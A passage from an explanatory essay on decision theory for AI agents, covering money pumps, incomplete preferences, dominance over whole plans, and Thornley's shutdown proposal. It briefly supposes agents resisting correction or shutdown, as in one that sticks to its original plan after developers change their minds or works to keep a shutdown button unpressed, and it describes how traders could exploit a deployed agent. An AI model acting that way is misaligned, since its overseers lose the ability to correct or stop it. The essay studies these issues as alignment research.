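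In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley replies that no theorem supports the prediction. Exploitation does not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences. Thornley also points out that the money pump for incomplete preferences doesn't force the agent to lose. The agent may accept both swaps, but it could refuse either one without acting against its preferences.

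### Two choices on one sheet of paper

A trader isn't necessary. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to make two hypothetical choices together. They could have $240 for certain or a 25% chance of $1,000, and they had to accept either a certain loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (84%) took the sure gain, and 87% took the risky loss. The four possible packages are:

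| Gain | Loss | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | Risky | 25% chance of +$240, 75% chance of −$760 |
| Risky | Sure | 25% chance of +$250, 75% chance of −$750 |
| Sure | Sure | −$510 for certain |
| Risky | Risky | 6% chance of +$1,000, 38% chance of $0, 56% chance of −$1,000 |

The package of the risky gain and the sure loss dominates the package of the sure gain and the risky loss, because it is the same gamble with $10 added. Yet 73% of the students chose the dominated package and only 3% chose the dominant one. When Tversky and Kahneman offered another 86 people a single choice between the two packages, all of them chose the better one.

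No option is dominated within its own pair, so a permissive agent that considers the pairs separately may repeat the students' mistake. A default-keeping agent will also repeat it if its defaults are the sure gain and the risky loss, because neither alternative dominates the default it would replace.

An agent that asks a human about each choice in turn relies on people like these students. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment and found that 28% of participants chose the dominated package with small real stakes, and about 60% did with large hypothetical stakes. When participants chose from a single list of all four packages, 0% chose the dominated one in the laboratory and 6% did in a survey of the US population. An agent should therefore ask its overseer about whole packages where it can. This may not always be enough, because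 in another of their examples 29% of people chose a dominated package from the combined list.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that complete preferences don't prevent the mistake. For example, someone who judges each choice separately and values a sum of money at its square root would value an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25, so they would choose a certain $26 instead. If both prizes were $300 larger, they would value the gamble at about $348.20, so they would choose it over a certain $348. Together, these two choices give them $326 or $426. The opposite choices would have given them $348 or $448, which is $22 more in either case.

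Two independent choices are enough to trap anyone in this way unless their attitude to a gamble stays the same when a fixed sum is added to every prize. If the gambles may be correlated, only risk-neutral people avoid the trap. This is an advantage of maximising expected value. When the results are added together, choosing the option with the highest expected value each time also gives the package with the highest expected value, which no other package can dominate. A permissive agent is at the other extreme because it has no fixed attitude to risk.

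### Remembering what the agent gave up

Thornley suggests fixing this with a rule that the agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up the improved ticket for $5, the agent would refuse the plain ticket and keep the cash.

This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if they are transitive, the agent knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The agent moves on to a further choice only if at least one option there is no worse than what it is giving up, so it has an acceptable option when it arrives.

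An agent that doesn't know what choices it will face later can end up with no permitted option. Suppose it gives up the improved ticket for the cash, and the trader then cancels the payment and offers the plain ticket or nothing. Both are worse than the improved ticket, so the policy forbids both, and the agent needs an exception to the policy that lets it take the better of the two.

The policy must also apply to packages of options chosen across decisions. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, an agent that takes the sure $240 gives up the package of the risky gain and the sure loss. Adding the risky loss to the $240 would make a package worse than the one it gave up, so the agent must accept the sure loss, for a certain net loss of $510.

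A deployed agent would need a reliable record of the options it has refused, shared among all copies that act for the same owner. Otherwise, a trader could buy the improved ticket from one copy and sell the plain ticket to another, or wait until the agent starts a new session with no memory of the first trade.

### Comparing whole plans

Designers could instead have the agent apply dominance to whole plans, where a plan specifies what the agent will do in every later situation. An agent that starts with the improved ticket would then reject the plan that ends with the plain one. If the agent starts with the plain ticket, swapping twice dominates keeping it, so even a default-keeping agent would accept both swaps. It would also reject the dominated package in Tversky and Kahneman's problem.

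Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a rule of this kind works in general. At each point the agent discards every plan it ranks below another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then choose any remaining plan that no other remaining plan beat at an earlier point. Its preferences don't have to be complete or even transitive. They only need to contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, and stochastic dominance meets this condition.

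When the agent knows what each choice leads to, it never ends up with a result that it ranks below another it could have reached, whether it makes a fresh plan at every step or works backwards from its last choice. Under uncertainty, fresh planning is enough to protect the agent as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Working backwards protects it even when the probability does depend on those plans, for example because someone predicts them. Without the exception for plans beaten earlier, an agent that works backwards can still lose.

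A third approach is for the agent to choose an undominated plan at the start and stick to it. This rules out money pumps by construction, but it is a poor fit for a corrigible agent. If developers change their minds halfway through, the agent will carry on unless its original plan already included obeying them. Replanning at each step leaves more room for correction.

All plan-level rules are hard to apply in practice because there are so many plans. Twenty separate choices between two options give more than a million packages. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people could combine realistic sets of decisions without help from computers. An AI agent can compare far more packages than a person, but it will still have to treat many of its choices separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker's results imply that even a slight tendency to treat choices separately can produce a dominated package.

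### Whether incomplete preferences are stable

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with missing preferences has a reason to fill them in. Suppose the two people in the pizza example are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and receive at most one offer. If they have mushroom, there is a 40% chance that someone offers anchovy for it. If they have anchovy, there is an 80% chance that someone offers pepperoni. Their vetoes lead them to refuse any offer.

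They could instead agree in advance to accept anchovy for mushroom, and toss a coin now to decide whether they would accept pepperoni for anchovy:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto both swaps | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Agree in advance | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The agreement leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and moves 20 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, which both people prefer, so it dominates the vetoes. The same holds for a single agent whose preferences have this structure. If a default-keeping agent could choose its own decision rule, following its default-keeping rule would lead it to adopt the agreement.

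Once the coin has landed, a utility function can describe everything the pair will do. It either ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, or ranks pepperoni and anchovy equally, with both above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences tend to become complete on their own, which would be a problem for Thornley's shutdown proposal.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to lack a preference. Wentworth and Lorell take it to mean that the agent won't trade either option for the other, as under the default-keeping rule, while Thornley takes it to mean that the agent sometimes chooses each, as it may under the permissive rule. In the online discussion of their essay, Thornley replies that their argument works only against an agent that vetoes swaps one at a time. An agent that looks ahead collects the gain without completing its preferences,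 while an agent that can't look ahead never notices the loss, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

Wentworth answers that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. In the pizza example, the pair must decide about anchovy before they know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Thornley responds by treating anchovy as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, and the agent would accept it with probability p, then taking anchovy gives a 0.5p chance of ending up with pepperoni and a 1 − 0.5p chance of ending up with anchovy. The agent can compare this gamble with mushroom and avoid any choice it ranks as worse.

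The pizza figures show what each side gets right. An agent that compares whole policies would reject the vetoes, but it could still accept only the swap to anchovy, only the swap to pepperoni, or both:

| Swaps accepted | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| To anchovy only | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| To pepperoni only | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 40% |

None of these policies dominates another, so avoiding dominated policies doesn't commit the agent to one utility function in advance. But each policy fits some utility function, so once the agent has settled on a policy, an observer couldn't distinguish the agent from one with complete preferences.

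### How past choices fill in missing preferences

Petersen calls it "trammelling" when repeated choices shrink the set of options an agent is free to choose. In the money pump, for example, an agent that gave up the improved ticket for $5 and is then unexpectedly offered the plain ticket must keep the cash. It behaves as though it preferred the cash to the plain ticket, although it can't rank the two.

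A rule against choosing anything worse than a rejected option can make an agent less cautious. In the earlier server example, a permissive agent may install the small patch or rewrite the software. Suppose it chooses the rewrite, but before it starts, the patch becomes unavailable and the company asks whether it would be better to leave the software alone. Neither remaining option dominates the other, so without the rule the agent could leave the software alone. But that is worse than the patch it turned down, so the rule requires the rewrite, with its 20% chance of an outage. Designers could prevent this by having the agent ignore rejected options that are no longer available when a human reopens a decision, but then anyone the agent mistakes for its overseer could use the money pump against it.

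Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows its possible future choices, because the agent was free to choose any of the acceptable plans at the start. Similarly, a mule that can't rank hay against water might pick a direction arbitrarily. Once it is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay.

If the agent discovers choices it hadn't considered, it keeps its freedom as long as those choices lead only to results it already knew about. New results can reduce that freedom. But suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Petersen proves that past choices then never force the agent to favour the best option in one group over the best in another. The trajectories in Thornley's proposal have this structure, since the agent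 can compare two trajectories only if they are equally long.

Prospects compared by stochastic dominance don't divide up in this way. A certain $20 dominates both the plain ticket and the $5, but the agent can't compare the ticket with the $5. The limit based on groups therefore doesn't apply to a dominance-based agent, but another of Petersen's results does. If the agent's preferences are transitive and the sequence contains no chance events, it remains free to choose among options it can't rank, as long as no option it has encountered dominates any of them. Someone could take this freedom away by showing the agent a dominating option and then withdrawing it.

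In the discussion of Petersen's essay, Wentworth objects that an agent's freedom to choose either way at the outset doesn't help with shutdown. Suppose an agent can't rank a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button against one in which nobody does. It picks one arbitrarily and may then work to make that plan succeed, whatever its operators want. Petersen replies that incomplete preferences are only one part of Thornley's proposal, and that timestep dominance is supposed to stop the agent from giving something up to influence the button. Trammelling adds preferences where the agent had none but doesn't reverse existing ones, so an agent that prefers compliance to an act of resistance should still prefer it. This answer covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up.

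### Expected value in the long run

Considering many choices together also makes risky options look better. Zhao describes an official who can respond to a disease in two ways. One has an even chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The other saves 400 for certain. Neither dominates, and many people would choose the certain rescue. But if 100 independent outbreaks occur, always taking the risk saves 50,000 people on average, compared with 40,000. It saves fewer than the safe policy only about 1.8% of the time. (Zhao's figure of 2.8% includes ties.)

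Over many outbreaks, the risky policy comes close to dominating the safe one. By Leshno and Levy's measure, the share of the area between the two curves where the risky policy is behind falls from 40% for one outbreak to about 0.4% for 100. It never reaches zero, however many outbreaks there are, because every risky response might fail. A default-keeping agent whose default is the safe response would therefore choose it in all 100 outbreaks, even if it compared whole plans. The uncertainty about the rest of the world that Tarsney relies on could make the risky policy dominate.

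Zhao's argument relies on theorems about expected utility, so it doesn't need stochastic dominance. The theorems show that, over a long enough series of choices, all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer the policy with the higher expected value. The exceptions are people for whom losses get exponentially worse as they grow. One such person, for example, would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10. Under stochastic dominance, even this person's disagreement can prevent one policy from dominating the other.

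Zhao then argues that people should follow the policy they prefer for the whole series, even when the safe option looks better in a particular case. Reasoning backwards from the last choice can lead a moderately risk-averse person to choose the safe option every time, even though they would have preferred to take the risk every time. They expect to choose the safe option last, which makes it more attractive in the choice before, and so on back to the first.

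The argument has limits, most of which Zhao acknowledges. It doesn't apply to someone with only a few decisions left, to a series in which one decision matters more than all the others combined, or to choices that would violate moral constraints. It also requires the risks to be independent. A hundred bets that each win $200 or lose $100 are attractive if each has its own coin toss. If a single toss settles them all, the only possible results are a gain of $20,000 and a loss of $10,000.

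Independence is the hardest condition for an AI agent to meet, because the same faulty scores influence every choice. In the earlier choice between a fair outcome worth v and an even gamble between 0 and 10, an agent that thinks v is 4, when it is really 6, takes the gamble every time. Over 100 independent choices it collects about 500 instead of 600. Repetition averages out the luck of the gambles but not the error in v, so a loss becomes almost certain. The long-run argument for maximising expected value therefore holds only if the values the agent assigns are roughly right.

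### Who could exploit a deployed agent

To run a money pump, someone needs control over the order of the offers and a pair of options that the agent can't rank. Such pairs are easy to find, since dominance leaves most pairs of prospects unranked. Suppose a trader repeatedly buys a ticket from a permissive agent for $5 and sells back an identical one for $6, and the agent accepts each unranked swap half the time. Each dollar of profit takes two acceptances, or about four offers, so 1,000 offers would cost the agent about $250.

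Choosing among undominated options by expected score would stop this, but it would make the agent a plain maximiser again. An easier defence against simple circles of trades is for the agent, or software that monitors it, to check whether a trade would return it to an earlier position with less money. This catches a human trader or another company's AI agent that repeats the same trick. Longer chains of trades, spread over several copies and many kinds of goods, would be harder to detect.

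Losses without an adversary may be the bigger problem. Suppose two copies of a company's agent each arrange a delivery that has an independent 1% chance of losing $10,000. One copy pays $900 for insurance, and the other declines the same cover when it is offered for $20. Neither copy has chosen a dominated option, but if they had made the opposite choices, the company would have faced the same risk and saved $880. The more choices an agent makes separately, the more often this is likely to happen. A common policy for all copies, such as a maximum price for covering a given risk, would prevent it, but the designers would have to decide how much avoiding the risk is worth. They would again have to trust a number, though a few such numbers are easier to check than a whole scoring function.

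Training might remove this exploitable pattern of choices, but perhaps by making the agent's preferences complete. Wentworth and Lorell note that training can shape an agent's preferences to reduce its losses even if the agent can't look ahead. Thornley accepts that training may make it hard to keep preferences incomplete, and that the agent might be indifferent to having them completed, since nothing gets worse from its current point of view. Both sides argue from theory and small examples, without experiments on trained agents.

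Whether training fills in an agent's missing preferences probably depends on the reward. If developers reward an agent with a single number, such as profit, the simplest way for it to avoid money pumps is to rank everything by that number. It would then be an expected value maximiser. Thornley's reward for variety discourages this, but only for preferences about how long the agent runs. To test for missing preferences after training, developers could train an agent on series of trades that include money pumps, then offer it new pairs of options that dominance doesn't rank, slightly improving one option in each pair. An agent that has learned to compare plans would avoid the money pumps but still sometimes choose either option in a new pair, even after the improvement. If the agent instead reliably chose the improved option, that would suggest that training had filled in the missing preferences.
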